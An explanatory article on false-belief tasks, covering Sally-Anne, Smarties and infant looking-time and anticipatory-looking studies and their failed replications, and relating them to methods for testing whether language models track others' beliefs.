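# Infant false-belief replications and the claim that language models track beliefs

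## False-belief tests, for children and for language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Psychologists soon asked the same about young children and came to rely on the false-belief task, in which someone holds a belief that the test-taker knows is wrong, and the test-taker must predict what that person will think or do. From 2005 on, several laboratories reported that infants too young to answer questions already understand false beliefs. That claim is contentious, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers still think children acquire theory of mind in the preschool years. A similar dispute has developed since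 2023 over large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after researchers gave them the stories that psychologists had written for children.

### Maxi, Sally and the Smarties box

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the original task in 1983. A boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Wimmer and Perner's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, gives the results for children who heard two such stories. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the first location both times, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Poor memory accounts for few of the errors, since 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location in only about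 20% of cases.

The test depends on Maxi being mistaken. If he had watched his mother move the chocolate, he would look in the drawer, and a child could answer correctly just by naming the place where the chocolate is. When a belief is true, the belief and the facts lead to the same prediction, so a correct answer does not show which one the child used. When the belief is false, the predictions differ. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, traces this reasoning to philosophers who commented on the chimpanzee work and wanted a test that an animal could not pass by reading behaviour alone. The version in which Maxi watches is still useful as a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character knows the facts and the correct answer changes. A child who says "cupboard" in both versions is probably following some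 other habit, such as naming the first place in the story.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, reduced the story to two dolls, and their version became the standard. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" As controls, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. The answer about Sally means little if the child gets either control question wrong, because the child has lost track of the story.

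Baron-Cohen and colleagues repeated the story with the marble ending up in the experimenter's pocket, to catch children who merely favoured one container. Of 27 typically developing children, averaging about four and a half years old, 23 passed both times. Of 20 autistic children, 16 failed both times, although their mental age was higher. All of them answered the control questions correctly, and those who failed pointed to the marble's real location, including the pocket.

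The Smarties task, which Perner, Leekam and Wimmer introduced in 1987, does not use a story. In the procedure described in *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999), the experimenter shows a 3-year-old a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The tube turns out to hold something else, a pencil in the original task. The experimenter then asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think is in the tube, and what the child thought was in it before it was opened. *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) treats these questions as measures of two abilities, understanding other people's false beliefs and tracking a change in one's own beliefs.

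### How children answer direct questions

These are all elicited-response tasks, in which the experimenter asks directly about a belief or an action. Their results are among the more stable findings in developmental psychology. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions and more than 4,000 children. Their main analysis uses 362 conditions with good controls in which the child judged someone else's belief. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months, they were right half the time. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so guessing would produce 50%. Average scores were significantly below this up to 41 months and significantly above it from 48 months. The below-chance scores show that the younger children repeatedly chose the object's real location rather than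 guessing out of confusion.

The fitted curve is simple enough to write down. If *p* is the proportion of correct answers, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months.

At 44 months, the odds of a correct answer are even. Each further year multiplies those odds by 2.94, so at 56 months about 75% of answers are correct.

Most variations in the task made no measurable difference. Children did equally well with puppets and real people, with moved objects and misleading boxes, and with questions about where Maxi will look and what he thinks. The Smarties question about the child's own earlier belief was as hard as the one about the friend. A score of 50% rises to about two thirds if the mother moves the chocolate to trick Maxi, if the child moves it, if the chocolate is gone by the time of the question, or if the experimenter states Maxi's belief outright. Scores also differed by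 country. At the age when American children reach 50%, Australian children reach 69% and Japanese children 40%. None of these factors helped younger children more than older ones. Even with the most favourable combination of story features, the statistical model predicts scores reliably above chance only from 40 months.

Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief changes during the preschool years. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) describe this as the standard reading, which holds that when children start passing false-belief tasks at around four, they are starting to think robustly and explicitly about mental representations.

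### Competence and performance

A child can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Psychologists distinguish competence, here the understanding of belief itself, from performance, which also depends on memory, attention, language and whatever else the test requires. Bloom and German (2000) point out that in the Sally-Anne task the child has to follow two characters through a narrative, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. Researchers who credit infants with an understanding of belief add that the child must also suppress the urge to name the real location and grasp what the experimenter wants to know. According to Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022), these researchers argue that such demands exceed what infants can process and so mask an understanding that is already there.

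Some evidence supports this. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between false-belief scores and executive function, the group of skills that includes holding back an impulse. The correlation is not conclusive, since it would also appear if children needed self-control to acquire the concept of belief. The 2001 meta-analysis counts against the idea that the tasks are merely too hard, because easier versions did not help the youngest children most, as that idea would predict. But children were asked a question in every condition it covered, so it cannot show what happens when they are not asked.

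That is why researchers wanted spontaneous-response tasks, in which they ask children no questions and measure looking or helping instead. An early hint came from Clements and Perner (1994), whose study Zimmer summarises. Children aged three to four and a half looked towards the place where a character wrongly thought an object was, but more than half of them gave the wrong answer when the experimenter asked. Psychologists already knew of similar gaps in other areas. Jean Piaget had concluded that infants under nine months do not know that a hidden toy still exists, because they do not search for it. Many later researchers argued that infants do know this but lack the memory or coordination to search.

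False-belief tests can overstate competence as well as understate it. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) discuss sceptics who doubt that even four-year-olds who pass the standard tasks are using a concept of belief.

### Giving the story to a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. These probabilities come from training on a very large amount of text. The model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Reasoning models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. An experimenter can test a model on the Sally-Anne story in two ways. One is to enter the story, ask where Sally will look, and score the reply. The other is to leave a sentence unfinished, such as "Sally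 will look for her marble in the", and compare the probabilities of "basket" and "box".

The choice between them raises the problem of competence and performance again. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared harder and easier ways of testing the same ability. To test grammar, for example, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more correct, which was the harder format, or checked which sentence it gave the higher probability. The harder format lowered scores, especially in models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or less training. They found the same pattern in word prediction and in two kinds of reasoning. None of their tasks involved false beliefs, but a small model that answers the Sally question wrongly may likewise still give "basket" the higher probability. Hu and Frank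 acknowledge that the easier format has a weakness, because the researcher has to supply the answer options and a model may give one of them a higher probability because the word is more common.

### From a response to a belief

Ivanova (2023), in *Running cognitive evaluations*, asks whether a model that passes a human test for some ability therefore has the ability. Whether the subject is an infant or a model, the argument for "yes" takes four steps:

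1. *The response differs between conditions.* The child says "basket" if Sally was away and "box" if she was watching, or the model's probabilities shift in the same way.
2. *The difference is reliable.* It appears again with new children or new stories, and when other researchers run the test.
3. *No simpler process explains it.* An account by novelty, attention, memory or word statistics, with no attribution of mental states, would not produce the same pattern.
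4. *The subject represents beliefs.* It keeps a record of what Sally thinks, separate from its own record of where the marble is.

A result can be reliable and still have a simple explanation. The textbook case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums, even with its trainer out of the room. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading small changes in the questioner's expression. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a talk at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference.

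Mitchell pairs it with a 2007 study of infants. Babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then mostly reached for the helper. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they changed which scene included the bouncing, the babies' preference changed with it. In 2015 the original study's first author reported new experiments that challenged this explanation. In 2024, after psychologists had disputed the cause of the preference for years, the first replication on the scale of 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

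A language model may pass a false-belief test because the Sally-Anne story, which is famous, appeared with its answer in the training text. This explanation hardly arises for infants. Frank (2023), an article on the gap between children and language models, therefore calls for clear positive evidence that models are passing a test and have not memorised it. The article also points out that children and models rarely take comparable tests, since children usually get simple tasks with plenty of support and models often get complex ones.

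### Proposals to borrow from child research

Michael Frank, the developmental psychologist who wrote that article, had argued in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) that developmental psychologists have long studied a kind of alien intelligence, namely children, and that their methods can help show what representations lie behind a model's behaviour. He meant these methods to complement the standard computational ones. Mitchell's talk builds on the essay with practical advice, including designing controls for alternative strategies, varying the test items, and studying errors as closely as successes. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) draws on animal research for the same purpose, to guard against both overstating and understating what AI systems can do.

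Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024), in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, object to the test question itself. From "Where will Sally look?", a test-taker can infer that Sally's point of view matters and roughly what sort of answer is expected. A system could learn to give that answer without representing anyone's belief. They recommend that researchers consider how a question shapes its answer and test skills they can define, such as representing a belief or a hope, instead of theory of mind as a whole. They also recommend scenarios with a known right answer, because a sophisticated test-taker might otherwise reason that Sally distrusts Anne and will look in the box, which the scorer would count as an error. They argue that a capable system should answer such questions and also reason about other minds unprompted, for example by noticing that someone is searching for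 an object and offering to help.

This last demand is harder to test in a language model than in a child, because a child looks around even when no one speaks, while a model produces nothing until it receives text. A fair equivalent might be a task that never mentions beliefs but that the model can do well only if it allows for what another person does not know. Gurney and colleagues take their example from psychology from studies of infants' gaze, which they acknowledge have a less than ideal replication record.

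## How looking time and anticipatory gaze were read as belief attribution

Researchers who study what infants understand about other people mostly measure gaze in one of two ways. In the violation-of-expectation method, they show an infant an outcome and time how long the infant looks at it. They interpret longer looking as a sign that the infant did not expect the outcome. In the anticipatory-looking method, they stop the scene just before the outcome and record where the infant looks, which they interpret as a prediction of what will happen next. The best-known early evidence that infants understand false beliefs comes from one study of each kind.

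### Fifteen-month-olds and the two boxes

*Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) adapted a procedure psychologists had used to study goals. In an earlier experiment of that type, infants watched an actor reach for one of two toys. The toys then swapped places, and the infants looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy than when the actor reached for the first toy in its new position. They seemed to expect the actor to still want the same toy.

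In the 2005 study, a toy was out of sight and an actor could be wrong about where it was. Each infant watched a small stage with a green box and a yellow box. In the first of three familiarisation trials, the actor opened doors in the back wall, picked up a toy slice of watermelon, played with it, hid it in the green box and kept her hand there until the trial ended. In the other two trials, she reached into the green box and stopped, as if to take the toy out again. An infant could learn from these trials that the actor wanted the toy and where she had put it.

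Next, each infant saw one belief-induction trial, which had four versions. The toy or one of the boxes moved, and the actor either watched through an opening in the back wall or could not see because the opening was shut. Then, in the test trial, she reached into one of the boxes and stopped, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked. The last column below gives the prediction if infants expect her to act on her belief.

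| Version | What the actor sees | Where the toy ends up | Where she thinks it is | Reach that should draw longer looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, green | The yellow box moves towards the green one and back | Green | Green | Yellow |
| True belief, yellow | The toy moves from green to yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| False belief, green | Nothing, while the toy moves from green to yellow | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
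| False belief, yellow | The toy's move to yellow, but not its return to green | Green | Yellow | Green |

Half the infants in each version saw a reach into the green box and half saw a reach into the yellow one. This made eight groups of seven infants, 56 in all, and each infant saw only one test trial. Onishi and Baillargeon tested another 14 infants but excluded them, mostly for inattention, fussiness or mistakes by parents and observers. They excluded four of the 14 because their looking times were more than three standard deviations from the average for their condition. That rule excludes infants based on the outcome being measured, and in a group of seven, one extreme looking time can change the average a lot.

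The infants looked longer when the reach did not fit the actor's belief. The interaction between her belief and her reach was significant across the whole sample, *F*(1, 48) = 31.24, and also among the false-belief infants alone, *F*(1, 24) = 16.69. The printed article shows the looking times in seconds only as bars in a chart, but the size of the difference relative to the spread among infants follows from the statistics. Of the 56 infants, 28 saw a reach that fitted the belief and 28 saw one that did not, so the gap in standard deviations is

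√31.24 × √(1/28 + 1/28) ≈ 1.5.

In psychology, an effect size of 0.8 already counts as large by convention. But an estimate from groups this small is imprecise, and small studies that reach significance tend to overstate the effect.

Onishi and Baillargeon could use the four versions to check whether infants held simpler expectations about the actor. If infants had expected her to go wherever the toy really was, their looking pattern would have been reversed in both false-belief versions. If they had expected her to return to the box she had used before, it would have been reversed whenever she believed the toy was in the yellow box. If they had expected her to go to the last thing she had watched, it would have been reversed in the version where she sees the yellow box move. The samples for these checks were small. Only 14 infants saw the yellow false-belief version, which is the only one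 of the two false-belief versions that separates the actor's belief from her habit of reaching into the green box.

### From a longer look to a belief

Several assumptions lie between "looked longer" and "expected her to act on her belief":

1. *The infants followed the scene.* They saw where the toy went and noticed whether the actor could see it too. They were certainly watching. All but five looked at the belief-induction events without a break, and none of those five looked away for more than 0.6 seconds.
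2. *They took the reach as a search for the toy.* In the test trial the actor only puts her hand into a box and stops.
3. *Longer looking meant surprise.* Onishi gave this reading to a reporter: "Kids, like adults, look at something that's surprising". But infants sometimes prefer to look at what is new and sometimes at what is familiar. Kosie (2023), writing with a large international group of infant researchers, describes the causes of these preferences as poorly understood.
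4. *The expectation came before the reach.* An infant might find a reach odd once it has happened without having predicted anything.
5. *The expectation was about one particular box.* The infant thought "she will look in the green box", and not merely "she will not find it".
6. *The expectation came from a belief.* A behaviour rule, meaning a learned regularity such as "people search where they last saw the thing", predicts the same reaches without any idea of belief.

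Onishi and Baillargeon discussed the behaviour rule and gave two reasons for preferring the belief explanation. First, they assumed that children are born with a system for interpreting actions in terms of mental states, which presupposes much of what the experiment was testing. Second, in experiments they had reported in conference papers, infants predicted where an actor would search even though she had not seen the toy disappear and had to work out its location from clues. They argued that infants would need a long list of rules to cover such cases, and that it was simpler to suppose that infants attribute beliefs.

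Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), who were sympathetic to the result, pointed out in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds* that the infants might have credited the actor only with ignorance and expected that "she will not find it". Someone who does not know where a toy is could look in either box, but earlier research suggested that young children expect an ignorant person to get the answer wrong. With only two boxes, the wrong box is also the one where the actor believes the toy to be, so infants would show the same looking times whether they attributed ignorance or a false belief to her.

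### Two-year-olds and the two windows

Southgate and colleagues designed their study to remove this ambiguity and to measure prediction, since a gaze that arrives before an action cannot be a reaction to it. Their participants, about 25 months old, sat on a parent's lap and watched videos on a screen with a built-in eye tracker. In the videos, an actor sat behind a panel with two windows, with a box in front of each.

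In the first familiarisation trial, a puppet put a ball in the left-hand box while the actor watched. The puppet left, both windows lit up and a chime sounded. After 1.75 seconds the actor reached through the left-hand window and took the ball. The second trial used the right-hand box and window, and ended as her hand touched the box. The light and chime signalled that a window was about to open, and replaced the spoken question used in older tasks.

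Each child then saw one of two test videos:

- *False belief 1.* The puppet puts the ball in the left-hand box, moves it to the right-hand one, and goes back to close the left-hand lid while the actor watches. A phone rings behind her and she turns round. The puppet takes the ball out of the right-hand box and leaves with it. She should think the ball is on the right.
- *False belief 2.* The puppet puts the ball in the left-hand box and the phone rings. While the actor is turned away, the puppet moves the ball to the right-hand box, takes it out again and leaves with it. She should think the ball is on the left.

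The actor then turns back, the windows light up, and the eye tracker records where the child looks first. The actor wears a visor and keeps her head centred. Ten adults who saw only this part of the video could not tell which window she would open.

The ball leaves the scene because, if it were still in a box, a child might look at that box simply because the ball was there. Its absence also makes both boxes the wrong place to search, so a child who thought only that the actor was ignorant would have no basis for choosing a window. Each video also controls for simpler explanations of correct looking in the other. Looking at the last place the ball was gives the correct answer only in the first video, while looking at the first place it was, or at the box the actor last attended to, gives the correct answer only in the second.

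Of the 20 children in the analysis, 17 looked first at the window that fitted the actor's false belief (nine of ten in the first version and eight of ten in the second). During the 1.75 seconds after the windows lit up, the children looked at that window for an average of 956 milliseconds and at the other for 496.

### What 17 out of 20 is worth

Suppose every child had chosen a window at random. The probability that 17 or more of 20 would pick the predicted one is

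(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013,

where the four numbers on top count the ways of getting exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 correct. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 0.0026, which Southgate and colleagues report as .003. Random guessing is therefore a poor explanation of these 20 children.

But the researchers had tested 36. They excluded 11 who did not look at the correct window in advance during the second familiarisation trial, because a child who is not anticipating anything cannot reveal what she thinks the actor will do. This rule does not favour the predicted side in the test, since it depends on an earlier trial. However, it means the result describes children who anticipate in this set-up, who may not be typical two-year-olds. The rule is also not strict, because a child who glanced at one of the windows at random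 had an even chance of passing. The design relies on children anticipating without being asked. Kampis and colleagues (2021) examined that assumption in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, where they tried to replicate the result and failed.

The analysis excluded five more children. The equipment could not be calibrated to one child's eyes, two looked away at the crucial moment, and two looked at neither window. If the last four had counted as failures, the score would be 17 out of 24, and the two-sided probability under guessing would rise to 0.06. That is the harshest way to treat them, and looking at neither window is not a wrong prediction. Still, the change in the result shows how much a small study can depend on a few decisions.

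Each version had only ten children. If children were guessing, a split of 8 to 2 or more extreme in either direction would occur about 11% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval around eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%. The second version alone therefore does not rule out guessing, yet it is the only version in which the belief and the ball's last position point to different windows.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers chose one measure and one set of exclusion rules before they saw the data. In 2007 psychologists rarely recorded such choices before collecting data. Southgate and colleagues call the first look their principal measure. The looking times support the same conclusion less strongly (*p* = .035), but they come from the same few seconds of gaze, so they are not independent confirmation.

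The study had no true-belief control. Southgate and colleagues explained that if the actor saw the ball being removed, there would be no clear prediction about what the actor would do, and that if the ball stayed, the actor's belief would match its real location. Both points are reasonable, but without that control the study did not test whether the children's gaze would change when the actor's belief was true instead of false.

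### Younger infants, and infants who help

Other researchers soon reported similar abilities at younger ages. Surian, Caldi and Sperber (2007), in *Attribution of Beliefs by 13-Month-Old Infants*, showed infants an animated caterpillar that always went behind the same screen to eat its preferred food, either an apple or a piece of cheese. In the test, a hand placed the two foods in reversed positions before the caterpillar arrived. According to Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, the infants looked longer when the caterpillar went to the food's new location, as though they expected it to assume that nothing had changed. Surian and colleagues' own abstract describes the finding slightly differently, saying that infants expected a search to succeed only when the animal had had access to the relevant information. An infant who thought that ignorant animals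 search in the wrong place would expect the same thing, and Southgate and colleagues made this point about the study.

Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, measured how infants helped someone rather than where they looked. A man put a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes. A second experimenter then moved the toy to the other box and locked both, either while the man was out of the room or while he watched. The man then tried and failed to open the first box and looked puzzled. If he had missed the move, he presumably wanted the toy, so helping him meant fetching it from the other box. If he had watched, he must have wanted the empty box for some other reason, so helping him meant opening it.

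At 18 months, 18 of 25 infants went to the toy's box when the man had a false belief, compared with 4 of 25 when he had seen the move. A simple liking for the toy cannot explain the difference between conditions. At 16 months, 20 of 25 infants went to the toy's box in the false-belief condition, but those in the true-belief condition split 14 to 11, no better than chance. Buttelmann and colleagues suggested that the younger infants might have found it hard to resist the toy.

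The 50 infants at each age were the ones who helped. Another 26 of the 16-month-olds did nothing, and 22 acted only with a parent's assistance. Among the 18-month-olds, 18 did nothing and 10 needed a parent. Including the infants who needed a parent made little difference to the results. The two conditions differed in the second experimenter's behavior as well as in what the man had seen. When he was out of the room, the second experimenter invited the infant to play a trick on him, giggled and made a hushing gesture. The experimenter did none of this when he was watching.

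### The early-competence interpretation

Many of these researchers concluded that children understand false beliefs in their second year or earlier, and attributed later failures on the older tests to performance rather than competence. Scott and Baillargeon (2009), in *Which Penguin Is This?*, set out the most detailed version of this view. They assume that infants are born with a two-part system for reasoning about agents. One part, at work in the first year, handles goals, knowledge and ignorance. When an agent lacks some information, the infant leaves it out and predicts from what remains. If the missing information is which of two boxes holds a toy, the infant has no expectation about where the agent will look. The other part, at work by the second year, keeps a separate version of the scene in which the toy is where the agent thinks it is, so the infant can predict which box the agent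 will choose.

On this account, an expectation about one box is evidence of belief attribution, as long as infants do not simply expect ignorant people to be wrong. Scott and Baillargeon examined that possibility with 18-month-olds and two toy penguins, one solid and one that came apart, which looked identical when whole. An agent always began with the divided penguin in pieces, hid a key in it and put it together. Then, in her absence, an experimenter assembled it under a transparent cover and put the solid penguin under an opaque one. The infants looked longer when the agent returned with her key and reached for the transparent cover. They apparently expected her to mistake the visible penguin for the solid one and search under the other cover. A rule about where she last saw the object does not obviously predict this, since she saw neither penguin go under a cover. In another experiment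 both covers were opaque, so the agent was ignorant rather than mistaken, and Baillargeon and colleagues count its results as further support for the belief interpretation.

Scott and Baillargeon divide the Sally-Anne task into three processes: representing Sally's false belief, using it to choose an answer, and holding back the urge to name the marble's real location. A spontaneous-response task requires only the first. They argue that young children fail the Sally-Anne task because the three processes together overload them, or because the connections between the brain regions involved are still inefficient.

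This explanation risks fitting any result. When young children point to the marble's real location, the explanation is that they failed to hold back. When Anne takes the marble away altogether, they have little to hold back but still perform at about chance, which Scott and Baillargeon attribute to the difficulty of choosing an answer. The account needs evidence in which the story stays the same and only the need to answer changes. Scott and Baillargeon (2017) describe such evidence in *Early False-Belief Understanding*. Children aged two and a half heard one adult ask another a question much like the Sally question, and looked longer when the second adult pointed to the object's current location, which was the wrong answer. In a picture-book version, children of the same age heard that a girl called Emily was looking for her apple. They looked more at the picture of her searching where she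 had left it than at the one of her searching where it now was.

Southgate and colleagues blamed a different demand. They suggested that young children take a question beginning with "where" to be about the object, and so point to the object. This would also explain why the youngest children in Clements and Perner's 1994 study did not look towards the right place, since the experimenter had wondered aloud where the character would look. On both explanations, young children understand false beliefs, but a demand of the task hides that understanding.

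### How strongly the authors put it

Onishi and Baillargeon wrote that their results "suggest" that 15-month-olds have a representational theory of mind, "at least in a rudimentary and implicit form". Surian and colleagues claimed support for an "incipient" ability. Buttelmann and colleagues were confident about 18-month-olds but wrote that the results at 16 months were "in the same direction but less clear". Southgate and colleagues were less consistent. In the abstract, they wrote that the data "demonstrate" anticipation that only the attribution of a false belief could explain. In the discussion, they wrote that the data "strongly suggest" this and are "inevitably open to a rule-based explanation", though they considered that explanation unlikely.

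Some of the first expert reactions were also conditional. Alan Leslie had long argued that children have an early-developing mechanism for understanding minds, so he had good reason to welcome the 2005 result. But in *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, Leslie (2005) introduced the "dramatic new support" from that result with the words "If correct".

The news coverage was bolder, mainly in its headlines. HealthDay's *Infants Are Able to 'Read' the Mind* (2005) first reports only that a 15-month-old "seems able" to understand that beliefs guide behaviour, but later says that the study "shows" it. The article also mentions a possible test for autism and quotes Onishi as saying that repeated failure "might raise a red flag". In the journal, Onishi and Baillargeon had proposed only that such tasks might open new research on early detection, if someone could adapt them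 for autistic children. The Association for Psychological Science's press release on the caterpillar study, *New Study Shows That Infants Have “Mind-Reading” Capability*, stayed closer to its source, since it quotes Surian calling the result "mind reading proper, however rudimentary".

The researchers qualified their claims less often in later reviews. By 2010, Baillargeon and colleagues described the ability as "quite robust" because it had appeared across different tasks, situations and kinds of agent. In 2017, Scott and Baillargeon called the 2005 result a "discovery" and early false-belief understanding "remarkably sophisticated". They cited evidence from infants as young as six months and counted more than 30 published reports with positive results, though this count does not show how many attempts found nothing.

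## What happened when the infant studies were repeated

In a direct replication, researchers repeat a study with the same materials and procedure, while in a conceptual replication they test the same claim with new ones. When a direct replication with enough participants fails, it casts doubt on the original result, whereas a conceptual replication may fail because of what the researchers changed. Most attempts to repeat the infant false-belief studies fall between the two. In many cases, researchers wanted to build on the published findings, ran the original task as a first step, and could not get the original result. In 2018, one volume of the journal *Cognitive Development* contained at least six papers that reported attempts to repeat such findings.

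### Looking time

In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues tried twice to reproduce the looking-time result that Onishi and Baillargeon published in 2005. They mainly wanted to know whether infants who do well on one false-belief task also do well on another, and whether those infants have better memory and self-control. To compare individual infants, they showed each one both possible outcomes, while each infant in the 2005 study saw only one.

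In the first attempt, 43 infants aged 17 to 20 months watched a woman slide a toy tomato into one of two boxes and close a curtain in front of herself. The tomato then slid along a track into the other box, apparently on its own. The woman came back and reached into either the box where she had left the tomato or the one that now held it. Infants who expected her to act on her false belief should have looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the tomato. The infants looked at that reach for an average of 18.3 seconds and at the other for 21.0 seconds, a difference that was not significant and was the opposite of the one predicted. The measurement was flawed because nearly a quarter of the trials ended at a 30-second limit while the infant was still looking.

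Onishi and Baillargeon advised on a revised version. Doors replaced the curtain to make it clearer that the woman could not see. A second experimenter now moved the tomato in full view, so that infants would not think the woman knew it could move by itself. Powell and colleagues also raised the limit to 60 seconds and tested 79 infants. Infants looked for an average of 16.5 seconds when the woman reached to the real location and 18.1 seconds when she reached to the believed one. The difference was again not significant.

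The first test trial alone can be compared with the 2005 design. Infants who saw the supposedly surprising reach on that trial looked at it for 17.4 seconds, and those who saw the other reach looked for 17.6. The reported statistics give a difference of about −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly −0.46 to 0.42), where a positive number would favour the belief account. Powell and colleagues estimated the corresponding figure in the 2005 study at about 1.4, based on its published chart. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain that gap. Either the first study greatly overstated the effect, or the effect depends on details of the procedure.

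Powell and colleagues do not call their experiments direct replications, though they note that their procedures matched those of other published studies with positive results. They also left out the true-belief condition, which would have tested whether these infants looked longer when the woman knew where the tomato was but reached elsewhere. Without that condition, the results cannot rule out that the display produced no expectations at all.

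Powell and colleagues interpret their results to mean that infants of this age notice when a person is unaware of something but do not predict what the person will do as a result. An infant who regards the woman as merely ignorant has no reason to expect one reach more than the other, and so looks equally long at both. They read several other looking-time studies the same way, including *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind* by Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018). They concluded that infants in these studies registered whether an actor was aware of the facts but did not routinely form a specific prediction from a false belief.

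### Anticipatory looking

The 2007 two-window study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra used two false-belief videos, and the difference between them matters for the replications. In one, called the last-place version here, the actor sees the ball change boxes and should search the last place it was. In the other, the first-place version, she misses the change and should search the first place it was. A child who just looks at the ball's last position therefore passes the last-place version and fails the first-place one.

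In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues used only the first-place version, partly because it leaves less room for such rules. They filmed new videos closely modelled on the originals and showed them to 48 two- and three-year-olds. In the second familiarisation trial, where the actor knows where the ball is, 27 children failed to look at the correct door before it opened. One more looked at neither door in the test. Of the remaining 20, seven looked first at the door that fitted the actor's belief.

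The team then ran a second experiment purely as a replication and registered the plan in advance. They wanted 50 usable 25-month-olds, two and a half times the original sample. This common rule of thumb gives a replication about an 80% chance of detecting an effect so small that the original study would have had only a one-in-three chance of finding it. They stopped after testing 78 children, because only 17 had met the criteria and at that rate they would have had to test about 230 to reach 50. Six of the 17 looked first at the correct door. As a group, the 17 looked significantly longer at the wrong door (721 milliseconds) than at the correct one (255).

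Adults watched the same videos and did better. Of the 54 who met the criteria, 36 looked first at the correct door, which guessing would seldom produce (*p* = .02). But the researchers had tested 115 adults, and 29 of them failed to anticipate where the actor would reach even when she knew where the ball was. Adults can undoubtedly work this out, so they evidently do not always look first at the place where they expect someone to reach.

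Schuwerk and colleagues also found a mistake in their materials. The light and chime lasted two seconds instead of one, so during familiarisation the door opened a second later than in the original study. Some children may therefore have learned to look after the period the researchers measured.

Zimmer reports that other teams had the same difficulty, with participants who did not reliably anticipate even in familiarisation. One was Kulke, Reiß and colleagues (2018), who tried to repeat several anticipatory-looking studies across the life span. Zimmer also lists their work among the partial replications, in which participants looked to the right place when a character's belief was true but performed at chance when it was false.

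*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* is the closest repetition, and Southgate and Csibra co-wrote it. The team used the original videos and changed only the telephone sound, which they replaced with a bell because toddlers in 2019 might not recognise an old ringtone. They registered the analysis before collecting data and tested 160 children aged about 25 months, half in Copenhagen and half in Budapest. While preparing the study, they discovered that the 2007 article had misreported the measuring period as 1.75 seconds after the signal, when it was 2.75 seconds. They analysed both periods and reached the same conclusion each time.

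The researchers excluded 70 of the 160 children for inattention, procedural errors or failing to look at either side in the test. They excluded another 41 for looking first at the wrong side in the second familiarisation trial. Of the remaining 49, 22 (45%) looked first at the side that fitted the actor's false belief. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60%, far below the 85% in the original study.

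| Sample | Tested | Analysed | First look fitted the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues, two-year-olds | 36 | 20 | 17 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, two- and three-year-olds | 48 | 20 | 7 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, 25-month-olds | 78 | 17 | 6 |
| Kampis and colleagues, 25-month-olds | 160 | 49 | 22 |

The difference is larger for the first-place version alone. Eight of ten children passed it in 2007, compared with 20 of 55 (36%) in the three later samples.

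Kampis and colleagues also re-examined the familiarisation trial in the 2007 study, in which 20 of 31 children looked at the correct window. The original researchers kept these 20 because they took them to be predicting the actor's reach. If children looked at random, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time. Many of the 20 may therefore have only been exploring the screen or reacting to the light. Kampis and colleagues concluded that most of them may have looked correctly in the test by chance too, and that the result should no longer count as evidence of false-belief attribution at this age.

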